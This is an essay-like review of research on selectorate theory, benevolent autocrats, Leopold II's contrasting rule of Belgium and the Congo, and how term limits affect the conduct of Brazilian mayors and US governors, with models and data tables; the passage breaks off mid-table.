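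Much of this dispute is about whether coalition size explains more than democracy does. Even if democracy proved the better predictor, constraints could still explain why rulers behave well, because elections, courts and a free press constrain them too. Clarke and Stone point out, however, that political scientists disagree about whether democracy works through institutions or through people's attitudes and behaviour. If it works partly through attitudes, some of its benefits come from the values of citizens and politicians.

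Character could also influence the size of the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observe that few dictators voluntarily make their countries democratic, while many elected leaders become dictators. A leader who wants to rule without interference has a motive to reduce the number of people whose support he needs. If he succeeds, his country will appear in the data as a case of bad rule under a small coalition, and researchers who run a regression will attribute the bad rule to his constraints even though it began with his ambitions.

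### Counting a dictator's supporters

Election rules show roughly how many votes a winner needs, but dictatorships rarely make clear how much support a leader needs. Where no formal institutions govern how one leader replaces another, it is hard to tell whether a leader needs the support of five generals or fifty. *The Logic of Political Survival* took the idea of a selectorate from a study of economic reform in China, but *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory for autocracies, questions how useful the concept is without such institutions.

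*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) examines China, Taiwan, Vietnam and the two Koreas. All of them had small winning coalitions for decades, yet some grew extraordinarily fast while others stagnated or suffered famine. China moved from near-total state control to markets and foreign trade after 1978, and Vietnam did the same after 1986. Neither change coincided with a shift in $W$ or $S$ as the 2003 book measured them.

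Hanson and Gallagher attribute the differences to who belonged to the coalition and what they wanted. In North Korea, the coalition consisted of the ruler's family, party elites and military officials, and economic reforms continued to protect the military and heavy industry. South Korea's rulers allied with big business, which profited from exports and private investment. Selectorate theory cannot represent this difference because it assumes that all supporters want the same mix of goods. Hanson and Gallagher also object that the theory groups political freedoms with health and education. Several of these governments provided schools and clinics while suppressing dissent.

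Hanson and Gallagher do not credit the good results to wiser or kinder leaders. They argue that the rulers of all five countries badly wanted industrial development, partly because they faced military threats, and that leaders' wisdom cannot explain why Maoist China and North Korea failed. Some of the failures may have been honest mistakes by people who believed in central planning. The number of supporters a dictator needs also predicts economic growth poorly, since growth varies widely between autocracies.

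In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a new measure of $W$ from the ratings of V-Dem, a research project that asks experts about countries' political systems. They compared it with eight other indicators of regime type by how well each predicted 30 measures of government policy. According to the summary filed with the paper's replication data, the new measure generally did better, both across all countries and among non-democracies alone. The result for non-democracies is more informative because democracy in the ordinary sense varies less among them.

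Even so, the new measure infers a coalition's size from a country's institutions. V-Dem considers this a weakness of most earlier studies and describes a newer dataset, by Knutsen and colleagues, that records which social groups support or oppose a regime and how large they are. Researchers could use such data to test whether a coalition's size or its membership matters more.

### One president and 119 districts

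A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared 119 Tanzanian districts after the 2005 election. The same party had governed the country since independence, and its presidential candidate won the most votes in every district. He needed one more vote than the runner-up to win a district, so the runner-up's total directly measured the size of the coalition he needed there. In about half the districts, the coalition he needed was less than 10% of adults.

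The national government gave some districts vouchers for subsidised maize seed, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat as a private good because officials could choose who received them. A district that required a coalition twice as large was about 69% less likely to get any. Poverty made no significant difference, although the scheme was supposed to help the agricultural economy. Public goods showed the opposite pattern. Districts that required a coalition twice as large had 57% more homes on the electricity grid and 7 or 8 fewer infant deaths per thousand. Those that required a coalition 10% larger had about 2% more health facilities. Education spending was not related to coalition size. Overall, 88% of the tests were consistent with the theory.

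Every district in the study had the same president, so his character cannot explain why one district had more clinics than another, just as Leopold II's character cannot explain why he behaved differently in Belgium and abroad. The study also compared the number of votes the party needed with the number it received. The votes received made a significant difference in only 38% of the tests, so the government does not seem to have simply rewarded the districts that liked it best.

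The study's main weakness is that its data cover only the period after the election, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge. They could not tell which districts already had electricity or clinics. The opposition may have been stronger in towns, which usually have more electricity and clinics. The study controls for population and poverty, but that may not be enough. Some of its categories are also debatable. For example, it counts road-building as a private good because construction contracts provide opportunities for corruption, although anyone can use a road.

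Tanzania also shows how a ruler can reduce the number of supporters he needs. Parliament had 323 seats, of which voters filled 232 directly. The president could rely on 16 appointed members, and his party received a proportionate share of 75 seats reserved for women. To reach a majority of 162, it therefore needed to win $X$ directly elected seats, where

$$X + 75\left(\frac{X}{232}\right) + 16 = 162$$

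This gives 111 seats, fewer than half of the directly elected seats. The party won about 96 more than that, which brought it some 30 additional reserved seats. The members in those reserved seats owed their places to the president, so he then needed the support of only about 80 directly elected members. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that he had given government posts to about that many members.

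### Why leaders provide less as the years pass

Gilli and Li (2021) describe earlier evidence for a "dictator effect", in which dictators who stay in office for a long time find it harder to carry out sound economic policies and their countries' institutions decline. A version of selectorate theory predicts this decline even if the ruler's wants never change, although people often take it as a sign that power has corrupted the ruler.

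Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles* (2026), drop the assumption that a new leader immediately knows whom he likes. He takes power with whatever supporters he can get, and then gradually finds out which ones he distrusts and replaces them. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two had gone by the end of the year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Suppose a share $h_0$ of the original supporters are people the leader will want to keep, and he identifies each of the others with probability $\lambda$ per period. After $t$ periods, the share he wants to keep is

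$$h_t = \frac{h_0}{h_0 + (1-h_0)(1-\lambda)^t}$$

and a supporter's risk of removal in the next period is $\lambda(1-h_t)$. If half the original supporters are keepers and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the risk is 15% in the first period, about 4% after five periods and less than 1% after ten.

New supporters know they may not last, so the leader has to pay them well now. Those who have kept their place for several years expect to keep receiving rewards, so they stay loyal for less. They are also readier to put down a revolt, because they have more to lose if the leader falls. Their readiness deters the public from rebelling, which gives the leader less reason to keep the public content. He spends less overall, and a larger share goes to his supporters as private goods.

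Melnick and colleagues tested this with data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, comparing each country with itself in different years. The longer a leader had been in office, the fewer public goods he provided, the more he restricted the press and public assembly, and the more his government used torture, but these changes were small compared with the effect of coalition size. Between a leader's first and tenth years, total rewards fell by about 13% of a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in the data. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one, from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, raised them by about one standard deviation. Freedom of assembly fell by 20% of a standard deviation over the same years in office and rose by 120% with the same increase in coalition size.

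The comparison may overstate the importance of coalition size, because the measure of coalition size and most of the outcome measures come from V-Dem's expert ratings. Experts who think well of a country might rate it higher on everything. Freedom of assembly also helps make it possible for a large coalition to choose a leader. This resembles Hanson and Gallagher's complaint that the theory's prediction about political rights is circular. When Melnick and colleagues used government spending on health, education and defence as outcomes instead, the effect of years in office was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

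The decline could also be a selection effect. If the leaders who last longest in a country are the more ruthless ones, later years in office will look worse even if no individual leader changes. To check this, Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with himself. The results for assembly and torture remained significant, but the other results did not. This may be because the average leader served only about four years, which leaves few years to compare.

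There is therefore reasonable evidence that individual rulers become more repressive with time, but it does not show why. Power may have changed their character, or loyal supporters may have made repression safer. Gilli and Li offer another explanation, based on differences in what members of the selectorate know about the kind of dictator they have. A useful test would be a ruler who loses many of his old supporters late in his career and must replace them. If Melnick and colleagues are right, he should become more generous again, because his new supporters do not yet know whether he will keep them.

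## How rare benevolent autocrats are

According to selectorate theory, a ruler with few supporters has a lot of money left to spend as he likes, so his character should show in how he spends it. A benevolent autocrat is a ruler without effective checks who uses his power for the good of his people. If most people would rule well without checks, history should contain many such rulers. Several economists have looked for them.

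Counting benevolent autocrats properly would require knowing what each ruler wanted and what other people could have forced him to do. A ruler who builds good roads because his generals own the trucking companies is not benevolent in this sense. Nobody has reliable evidence of motives for hundreds of rulers, so most studies look at growth in income per person instead. Growth depends on a ruler's intentions, his skill, and luck, such as the world price of the country's main export. An economy can also grow quickly while the government jails its critics.

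*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) defines a benevolent autocrat as one who wants to maximize economic output and intervenes in markets only to correct their failures. The definition suits this measure, but it makes a ruler who gives up some growth to treat the sick less benevolent than one who does not.

### The usual examples

The rulers most often called benevolent autocrats include Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, and Paul Kagame of Rwanda. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011) quotes the economist Gary Becker, who argued that visionary leaders can accomplish more when legislatures, courts and the press do not constrain them. Becker's examples included Deng's decision to give Chinese farmers private incentives, after which farm output rose dramatically.

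A related argument, the "Lee thesis", holds that an autocrat can accept short-term losses for long-term benefits because he does not have to win the next election. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, distinguish patience from benevolence. An autocrat may plan decades ahead without giving much weight to his people's welfare.

These examples seem more persuasive than they should because people start from the successes. Easterly sorted 102 developing countries by their average growth per person between 1960 and 2008. Ten were big successes, growing by more than 4% a year, and nine of those were autocracies. But the sample contained 89 autocracies, so only 10.1% of autocracies were big successes, compared with 9.8% of all the countries. Ten other autocracies were big failures, with average growth below −0.5%. Of the 13 democracies, one was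 a big success and none was a big failure.

The successes also get more attention. Over the same period, the *New York Times* published an average of about 42,000 articles on each highly successful autocracy and about 5,700 on each failed one. Easterly also urges caution about Kagame's record because developing countries in general grew well between 2003 and 2008.

### Does growth change with the ruler?

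Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and economists call this the autocratic gamble. One explanation is that some autocrats are good and others are terrible, while democracies restrain both kinds of leader. If so, growth should be fairly steady under each autocrat and change when a new one takes over.

Easterly tested this by separating the variation in annual growth between leaders' terms from the variation within them. Among 1,073 autocratic leaders between 1858 and 2004, differences between leaders accounted for 45% of the variation, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points between terms and 6.3 within them. In a second dataset, with 315 autocratic leaders between 1952 and 1999, they accounted for 29%, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 5.1. The share under democracy was 55% in both datasets. In a smaller version of the second dataset, which followed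 the same 75 countries throughout, the estimated influence of autocrats was slightly greater than that of democratic leaders.

Some of the variation between leaders is also due to chance, because an average over a few volatile years can be high or low by luck. Easterly simulated growth in a world where leaders made no difference, and the simulated autocrats still differed by 4.0 points in the first dataset and 2.9 in the second. Subtracting the variance due to chance gives a rough estimate of the real differences. For the second dataset, this is

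$$\sqrt{3.29^2 - 2.94^2} \approx 1.5$$

percentage points a year. The same calculation gives about 4.1 points for the first dataset. Both figures include differences between countries as well as between their rulers. The lower one agrees with an estimate based on leaders who died in office. Even an extra 1.5 points a year would make a country about 35% richer after 20 years, so autocrats can matter a great deal without explaining most of the variation in growth.

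### Estimating what one leader contributed

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders with a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They first removed the average growth of the leader's region in each year. Then they compared growth under that leader, $\bar g$, with growth under the country's other leaders, $\bar g_{\text{other}}$:

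$$\hat\mu = \psi\,(\bar g - \gamma\,\bar g_{\text{other}}), \qquad \psi = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_c^2(1-\gamma) + \sigma_e^2/T}$$

The leader's estimated contribution to growth is $\hat\mu$. The term $\gamma$ is higher when growth under the other leaders is a better guide to the country's own trend. The factor $\psi$ shrinks the estimate towards zero when the record is noisy. The size of $\psi$ depends on how much leaders differ ($\sigma_\mu$), how much countries differ ($\sigma_c$), how much growth fluctuates from year to year ($\sigma_e$) and how many years the leader served ($T$).

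For autocracies, Easterly and Pennings put the three standard deviations at about 1.35, 0.72 and 5 percentage points. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and growth under a ruler is 4 points higher than the comparison predicts. After five years, the formula gives an estimated contribution from him of about 1 point a year, with a 95% range from −1.3 to 3.3, so five years of such growth are not enough to show that he helped. After 20 years, the estimate is about 2.2 points, with a range from 0.4 to 4.0.

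Of 646 leaders who served at least three years between 1951 and 2014, only 44 made a contribution clearly different from zero, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. Democratic leaders made up 27% of the sample but 42% (11 of 26) of those with clearly positive contributions. The table shows some well-known rulers whom Easterly and Pennings classify as leaders of autocracies or countries in transition.

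| Ruler | Years counted | Average annual growth per person | Estimated contribution | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seretse Khama, Botswana | 15 | 9.6% | 3.3 points | 1.3 to 5.2 |
| Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore | 30 | 6.3% | 2.1 points | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Park Chung Hee, South Korea | 19 | 6.4% | 1.8 points | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire | 31 | −3.2% | −2.0 points | −3.6 to −0.3 |
| Idi Amin, Uganda | 8 | −3.0% | −2.7 points | −4.5 to −1.0 |

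Lee is on the list of clear successes, but Deng is not. Deng ranks only 186th because China's growth was very volatile and most other Chinese leaders also had high growth. Kagame is not in the sample because he was still in office when the data ended. Khama has the highest estimate of all, but he is a doubtful example of an autocrat. Easterly and Pennings classify countries by their average democracy rating over the whole period, while Millemaci and colleagues mention Botswana as a new democracy that made farsighted decisions.

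Good and bad leaders may be common but hard to identify, so the short list does not mean that good rulers are rare. In simulations where annual growth fluctuated by only 1 point instead of 5, about 40% of leaders stood out clearly. Judging leaders by average growth was less accurate in the simulations than assuming that they were all the same, with a typical error of 3.2 points compared with 1.5.

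### More bad records than good ones

Rizio and Skali asked how many autocrats had unusually good or bad growth records, without trying to measure exactly how much each one contributed. They estimated growth under each of 661 autocrats, using data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They called an autocrat "growth-positive" if growth under him was significantly above the benchmark, and "growth-negative" if it was significantly below. Chance alone should put about 2.5% of autocrats in each group.

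They found that 3.3% of autocrats were growth-positive, which is not significantly more than chance would produce, and 6.8% were growth-negative, which is significantly more. They repeated the test with different definitions of autocracy, delayed effects and controls for commodity prices, among other changes. Across 68 versions, growth-positive autocrats were never significantly more common than chance at the usual 5% level. The pattern was similar for public spending on health and education. None of the 661 autocrats had a significantly better record than democracies at avoiding large recessions.

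The main test in effect compares each autocrat with average growth in democracies, and growth under autocrats was about 0.8 points lower on average. If all autocrats were equally good and this gap had nothing to do with individual rulers, about 7% would still count as growth-negative and only 0.7% as growth-positive. This assumes that annual growth fluctuated by 5 points and that every autocrat served nine years, close to the actual average. The excess of bad records could therefore come from whatever slows growth in autocracies in general. By the same reasoning, the 3.3% of autocrats who count as growth-positive should be compared with an expected 0.7%, so there are more of them than chance would produce.

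The most autocratic countries also fit the general pattern less well. When Rizio and Skali looked only at full autocracies, 4.7% of rulers were growth-positive and 5.8% were growth-negative. The 4.7% is only weak evidence that growth-positive rulers were more common than chance would predict. Still, if character matters most where checks are weakest, we would expect both unusually good and unusually bad rulers in these countries.

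Rizio and Skali then compared growth just before and just after these rulers took power. They found no statistically significant change for the growth-positive autocrats and concluded that most of them had benefited from earlier success. However, the estimated improvements were about 3 to 4 percentage points a year, with standard errors of roughly the same size, so these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a large improvement from none. Growth was significantly lower after growth-negative autocrats took power, but this is partly to be expected, since the researchers had selected them for low growth during their terms.

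### Looking beyond growth

A benevolent ruler should care about more than income. Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that if some autocrats grow their economies because they care about their people, the autocratic gamble should also appear in other things people need. A ruler who only wants a larger economy to tax might neglect those needs.

They built an index of "long-term benevolence" from six of V-Dem's expert ratings, covering more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Three concern what governments provide: equal access to basic education, equal access to basic health care, and spending on public goods instead of favours for particular groups. The other three concern how political elites make decisions: whether they give public reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. They combined the six into one number using a standard statistical technique, and that number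 captured about two thirds of the variation in the ratings.

In the 2010s, 19 of the 20 highest-scoring countries on the index were democracies, and the exception, Singapore, ranked 20th. All but one of the 20 lowest-scoring countries were autocracies. After Millemaci and colleagues controlled for geography, religion and legal history, the average gap between democracies and other countries was still large, at between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations depending on the decade. They also found that, for any threshold score, the share of democracies above it is at least as large as the share of autocracies. Autocracy is therefore a gamble on growth but not on this index, and the researchers conclude that when autocrats deliver fast growth, they probably do so out of self-interest.

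This is better evidence than growth alone, but the index measures what governments do and how they justify it, not what rulers want. A selfish prime minister may explain his policies and answer objections because parliament and the press force him to, and a kind dictator may build clinics without explaining anything. Selectorate theory predicts better schools and clinics in democracies even if all rulers have the same motives. The findings therefore count against relying on benevolent autocrats, but they cannot show how much of the democratic advantage comes from rulers of better character.

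### Personal rule and long rule

In some autocracies, called personalist regimes, one person holds the decisive power, while in others a party, army or council may restrain the leader. *The Personalist Penalty*, a 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the economic disadvantage of autocracy is concentrated in personalist regimes.

An autocrat who must answer to a party has less freedom to act on his own values, good or bad. If most people who escaped that constraint used their freedom well, personalist regimes should do better than other autocracies. The penalty suggests that they do not, but the reason is unclear. The people who manage to push aside their party or army may be unusually ruthless, and a decent person in the same position might do better.

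Evidence on long rule is mixed. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay, like a bandit who has settled down, gains from letting the economy grow because he can keep taxing it. Millemaci and colleagues cite some studies that link longer tenure to more secure property rights and others in which growth declines as autocrats age. The "dictator effect" studied by Papaioannou and van Zanden, described earlier, also counts against long rule. If Olson is right about some long-serving rulers, they are examples of good incentives, since a selfish man in their position would also want growth.

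### Why there may be so few

Even if benevolent autocrats are rare, it does not follow that most people would rule badly without checks. The rulers in these studies are not a random sample of humanity. Let $b$ be the share of people who would rule well without checks, and suppose that everyone else is $r$ times as likely to gain that kind of power. The share of benevolent people among autocrats is then

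$$\frac{b}{b + r(1-b)}$$

If 30% of people are benevolent ($b$) and everyone else is five times as likely to gain power ($r$), about 8% of autocrats are benevolent. The share would be the same if 8% of people were benevolent and everyone had an equal chance of power. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence about who seeks power and who wins it, in addition to a count of benevolent autocrats.

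A benevolent autocrat might also introduce free elections and so stop being an autocrat. This could leave some of the best rulers out of the count, but the effect seems small. Rizio and Skali found that only 21 of 1,411 leaders' tenures included a change from autocracy to democracy. When they counted those leaders' whole time in office, the share of growth-positive autocrats was still 3.3%.

A well-meaning ruler might have to spend so much on paying supporters that he can't help anyone else. This excuse is weaker the more money he has left after paying them, and a ruler who needs few supporters should have a lot left. Mobutu is hard to excuse this way, because he accumulated about $5 billion, by the estimate Rizio and Skali cite, while average incomes in Zaire fell by at least half.

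Some rulers do harm through ignorance. Rizio and Skali cite Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to famine, as a disaster that can happen without a ruler behaving like a bandit. Autocrats may be especially prone to such mistakes because people who fear a ruler are unlikely to tell him that his policy is failing. If so, checks would help even a ruler with excellent values by letting others point out his mistakes.

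Poor data add to the uncertainty. Easterly and Pennings cite research that estimated economic activity from the brightness of lights at night and found that autocracies overstate their growth. Correcting for this would make some of their apparent successes less impressive. Easterly and Pennings also found that which leaders stood out often changed when they used other sources of growth data.

Strong growth under an autocrat may have little to do with benevolence. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Besley and Kudamatsu in which autocracies grow well when a strong selectorate can remove a leader who performs badly. In another model, a dictator who owns a large part of the economy promotes growth because he profits from it. Rizio and Skali therefore treat their count of growth-positive autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones. That would be correct if every benevolent autocrat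 produced unusually high growth, but the count would miss any who failed to do so because of bad luck or bad advice.

### What the exceptions can show

Defenders of exceptional rulers can fairly object that annual growth figures miss lasting reforms. If Deng's changes made China grow faster under his successors, comparing him with those successors makes him look less exceptional. Easterly and Pennings accept that their method would not give enough credit to leaders such as Deng or Nelson Mandela, who may have permanently changed their countries, so Deng's failure to stand out is not evidence that he made no difference. As a partial remedy, they compared leaders only with their predecessors, but the overall results barely changed.

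Lee has the strongest case of the three. His estimated contribution to growth is clearly positive, and Singapore also scores well on education, health care and the quality of public decisions. But Singapore's top-20 score is for the 2010s, long after he stopped leading the government, so it reflects his successors and the institutions they inherited. He also faced some checks. Rizio and Skali describe Singapore as largely autocratic but with some democratic features.

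One clear case would refute the claim that nobody can govern well with few checks. Lee's record nearly does, although we can't tell from it whether he governed well because he cared about Singaporeans or because his own position depended on the country's success. It is also weak evidence about how well the next ruler with similar powers will govern. China's one-party state, for example, was led by Mao and then by the very different Deng.

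Anyone who wants to give a ruler unchecked power has to judge him beforehand, and has to be very sure of that judgement if a bad ruler could do great harm. Easterly and Pennings had complete growth records for hundreds of leaders, and for 93% of them they could not tell, even in hindsight, whether the leader had helped or harmed growth.

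## The same person under different constraints

A man who rules two countries at once is better evidence of how constraints affect a ruler's behavior than growth records are, because he brings the same values to both countries. Growth records cover different rulers in different countries, so they cannot show how one ruler would have behaved if more people had been able to stop him.

The best-known example is King Leopold II, the constitutional monarch of Belgium from 1865 until he died in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a "nearly-perfect natural experiment".

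### One king, two countries

In Belgium, Leopold governed through ministers who needed the support of an elected parliament. He openly regretted these limits, but he had more power than most constitutional monarchs and twice removed cabinets because he disapproved of their policies. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned employing children under 12 and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

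The Congo had no parliament and no voters. Leopold took ivory from it at first and later rubber, which local people had to gather under quotas he set. An armed force, the Force Publique, enforced the quotas. Its men earned low wages but large commissions on what they delivered, and no law limited how they got it. They beat, mutilated and killed people who fell short. They also cut off right hands to prove to their officers that they had been killing rebels, and because hands earned rewards, they cut off children's hands too. Bueno de Mesquita cites estimates of up to ten million people killed, although any such total is very uncertain. Leopold's agents built roads only where they helped move rubber, and almost all the goods he sent there were weapons.

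Leopold's age cannot explain the contrast, because he ruled both countries at the same time. He had already owned the Congo for four years when he supported Belgium's child labour law. If absolute power had made him cruel by then, Belgium's institutions prevented that cruelty from shaping its laws.

Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop selectorate theory, attributes the difference to the number of supporters Leopold needed. In Belgium, Leopold depended on governments with fairly broad support, so he gained by promoting policies that benefited many people. In the Congo, he needed only the men he hired, and he could keep them loyal by letting them grow rich at everyone else's expense.

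### Problems with the experiment

Belgium's laws are a poor measure of Leopold's own conduct, because ministers and parliament did much to shape them. An indifferent king might have signed the same child labour law. To show that Leopold himself made a difference, Bueno de Mesquita compares Belgian fuel consumption during Leopold's reign with other years between 1830 and 1991. He concludes that Leopold strengthened its growth, but his estimates suggest the opposite. The logarithm of fuel consumption rose by about 0.02 a year during the reign and about 0.04 a year outside it, so growth was roughly half as fast under Leopold.

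Leopold also did not need the support of most Belgians. Early in his reign, only 137,000 people could vote in a country of nearly six million, so a majority of voters was little more than 1% of the population. Most of the workers who gained the right to strike probably could not vote. Politicians may have helped them because they feared unrest, or Leopold may have cared about them somewhat. The biographer Barbara Emerson, who is generally hostile to him, found that he favoured relieving misery throughout his life "in a spirit of benevolent paternalism", though he did not extend any such benevolence to the Congolese.

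A more serious problem is that Leopold chose how to govern the Congo, whereas in a proper experiment somebody else would have decided his constraints. *The king's most eloquent campaigner* (Vandersmissen 2011) describes how Leopold studied colonies on his travels before he became king, and later recruited scholars, lawyers and journalists to help him create a possession under his personal rule. He flattered his advisers and dropped them once they were no longer useful. One of them, Emile Banning, lost his place in the early 1890s over the situation in the Congo.

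Bueno de Mesquita counts Leopold's choice of institutions as a success for selectorate theory, which predicts that any ruler who can will arrange to need very few supporters. But an unusually greedy man would be likely to make the same choice, even if other rulers would not. Leopold's private ownership of the territory is less revealing. Vandersmissen explains that Belgian politicians thought colonies were expensive and might endanger the country's neutrality, so Leopold had little hope of obtaining one through the state. Once he owned the territory, though, he could have abolished the commissions or punished the killings.

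The two countries also differed in ways that had little to do with how many supporters Leopold needed. Belgium already had working public services, and he lived among its people, whereas he never set foot in the Congo and relied on agents to act for him there. Race probably mattered too. European scholars of the time ranked peoples from "primitive" to "superior", and according to Vandersmissen the Belgian ruling classes readily accepted this ranking and what it implied for governing colonies.

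### Mobutu and the question of racism

To separate the effects of racism from those of institutions, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, a later ruler of the same territory. Mobutu took power in 1965, five years after the Congo became independent, and ruled for 32 years. He was the same race as his subjects and belonged to the same tribe as many of them. Like Leopold, he relied on a small group of supporters and became extremely rich. He quickly eliminated competitive elections and apparently stole much of the country's foreign aid. Under him, incomes were well below the African average and torture was more common than in most of Africa. He was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Because racism cannot explain how Mobutu ruled, Bueno de Mesquita argues that institutions can explain much of Leopold's rule without it.

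The comparison shows that the Congo could suffer terrible rule without a racist ruler, but racism may still have made Leopold's rule worse. By Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, Leopold's regime may have killed more than ten times as many people as Mobutu's. Mobutu was also not a typical person placed in Leopold's position, since he had taken power and then eliminated most of his political opponents. In *Dateline Congo* (The Globalist, 2010), adapted from one of his books, Bueno de Mesquita doubts that madness explains such rulers, because so many mad people seem unlikely to rise to power and keep it for decades. This argument is weaker for ruthlessness, which may help people gain power and keep it.

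The Congo also shows that a ruler's need for people's work protects them only if they can refuse to do it without suffering something worse. Leopold needed Congolese labour to gather his rubber, just as other kings need taxpayers, but his soldiers could force people to work.

The campaigner Edmund Morel noticed that riches were leaving the Congo while little except weapons went in, which suggested slave labour. Evidence of atrocities grew until foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to give up the territory in 1908. He was therefore under some outside constraint even in the Congo, but it took 23 years to end his rule there.

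The case shows that the same man could support legal protection for Belgian children while profiting from the mutilation of Congolese children. A Belgian who knew only his record at home would have had little reason to expect what he did abroad. But the case cannot show that any other man would have done the same in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some rulers with few supporters have civic motives, and he names Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping. He thinks the ruler of the Congo comes closer to the real Leopold, because there Leopold was free to choose. This is a judgement about Leopold's character, and it leaves open whether a better man would have chosen differently.

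### Mayors who can and cannot run again

Findings from studies of many officials are less likely to depend on one unusual person. Term limits are useful in such studies because they remove the chance of re-election but leave the rest of the job mostly unchanged.

A constitutional amendment in 1997 let Brazilian mayors run for a second consecutive term. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities, chosen by public lottery, spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to measure how much of this money was lost to rigged contracts, embezzlement and inflated prices. In 270 of these municipalities the mayor was in a first term and could run again, while in the other 206 the mayor was in a second term and could not.

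Corruption affected 7.4% of the audited money under second-term mayors and 5.5% under first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan put the difference at 27%. After they controlled for characteristics of the mayors and municipalities, the gap widened from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 in an average municipality.

The first-term and second-term mayors were mostly different people, so the gap in corruption between them could reflect who they were as well as their incentives. Second-term mayors had won an extra election and had more experience, and they may have governed places that tolerated corruption. Ferraz and Finan therefore repeated the comparison with more similar groups.

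| Comparison with second-term mayors | How much less first-term mayors stole, as a share of audited money |
|---|---|
| All first-term mayors | 2.7 points |
| Municipalities where the previous mayor ran again, allowing for how narrowly he won or lost | 2.8 to 4.7 points |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 points |
| First-term mayors whom a statistical model expected to win re-election | 3.4 points |
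| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 points |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or a local legislator before | 2.7 points |

All the estimates have the same sign, although the last one and some of those based on narrow wins and losses are too imprecise to be statistically significant. The comparison with mayors who later won re-election is less reliable because publishing the audits made it harder for corrupt mayors to win, so the winners were likely to have cleaner records. Ferraz and Finan therefore included mayors who were predicted to win, and based the predictions on places that the government had not audited before the election.

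First-term and second-term mayors committed about as many of the offences that voters rarely notice, such as awarding contracts with too few bidders. First-term mayors committed about 3% more, a difference well within the range of chance. If second-term mayors had stolen more because they had learned how, they should have committed more of these offences too. First-term mayors also put more effort into visible projects as the election approached. In their first year they were about 6 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to obtain a federal grant for public works, but by the election year they were about 8 points more likely.

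The gap was smaller where voters had local news. In places without a local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors stole a share of the money almost 10 percentage points larger than first-term mayors did. In places with local media, the difference was only 1.4 points. Ferraz and Finan explain that a corrupt mayor who expects voters to find him out gains little from behaving well, so he steals while he can and then loses the election. As a result, fewer corrupt mayors reach a second term. Compared with mayors elsewhere, first-term mayors in places with local media were more corrupt by about 3 points, and second-term mayors were less corrupt by about 5.

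*How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior*, a study of US state legislatures, objects that earlier studies of term limits cannot fully separate incentives from selection, because politicians who win enough elections to reach a limit may differ from those who don't. This could explain the gap in Brazil only if re-elected mayors were more prone to corruption than the rest. That is possible if people who are good at winning elections are also good at stealing, but the comparison with equally successful first-term mayors makes it less likely.

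### Deterring bad conduct and selecting good people

Fearon also emphasized the trade-off between discipline and selection that appears in the model by Kartik and colleagues. To deter bad conduct, voters must be willing to remove an official with a poor record even if the challenger is no better. Voters who only want the better person for the next term may keep him if they still prefer him to the challenger.

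In 1995, Timothy Besley and Anne Case found evidence of deterrence. Between 1950 and 1986, US states taxed and spent more per person under governors who could not run again. Besley and Case assumed that governors who make more effort can provide services at lower cost. However, when they extended the data to the mid-1990s, the difference had gradually disappeared. They suspected that they had left out an important factor.

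In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose proposed that the missing factor was the governors' competence. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wrote about Leopold.) In the early postwar years, most governors who could not run again were limited to a single term, so voters had never had a chance to judge them as governors. Many states later allowed two terms, so governors there who could not run again had already won re-election.

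A simplified version of their model shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose a share $m$ of new governors are competent. A competent governor always succeeds if he works hard and succeeds with probability $g$ if he does not, while an incompetent one always fails. Governors work hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only those who succeeded.

| Governor | Chance of success | If $m = 0.5$ and $g = 0.6$ |
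|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot run again | $mg$ | 30% |
| First term, can run again | $m$ | 50% |
| Second term, cannot run again | $g$ | 60% |

New governors are equally competent on average whether or not they can run again, so the difference in performance between those who can and those who cannot, $m(1-g)$, is due to deterrence. Governors who cannot run again have no reason to work hard in either a first or a second term, so the difference in performance between first-term and second-term governors in this group, $g(1-m)$, is due to competence. In this example, re-elected governors who no longer work hard perform better on average than new governors who do.

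Alt and colleagues made the same comparisons in 14 states that moved from one-term to two-term limits, using data from 1950 to 2000.

| Outcome | Effect of being able to run again, among first-term governors | Effect of being in a second term, among governors who cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.7% lower | 4.0% lower |
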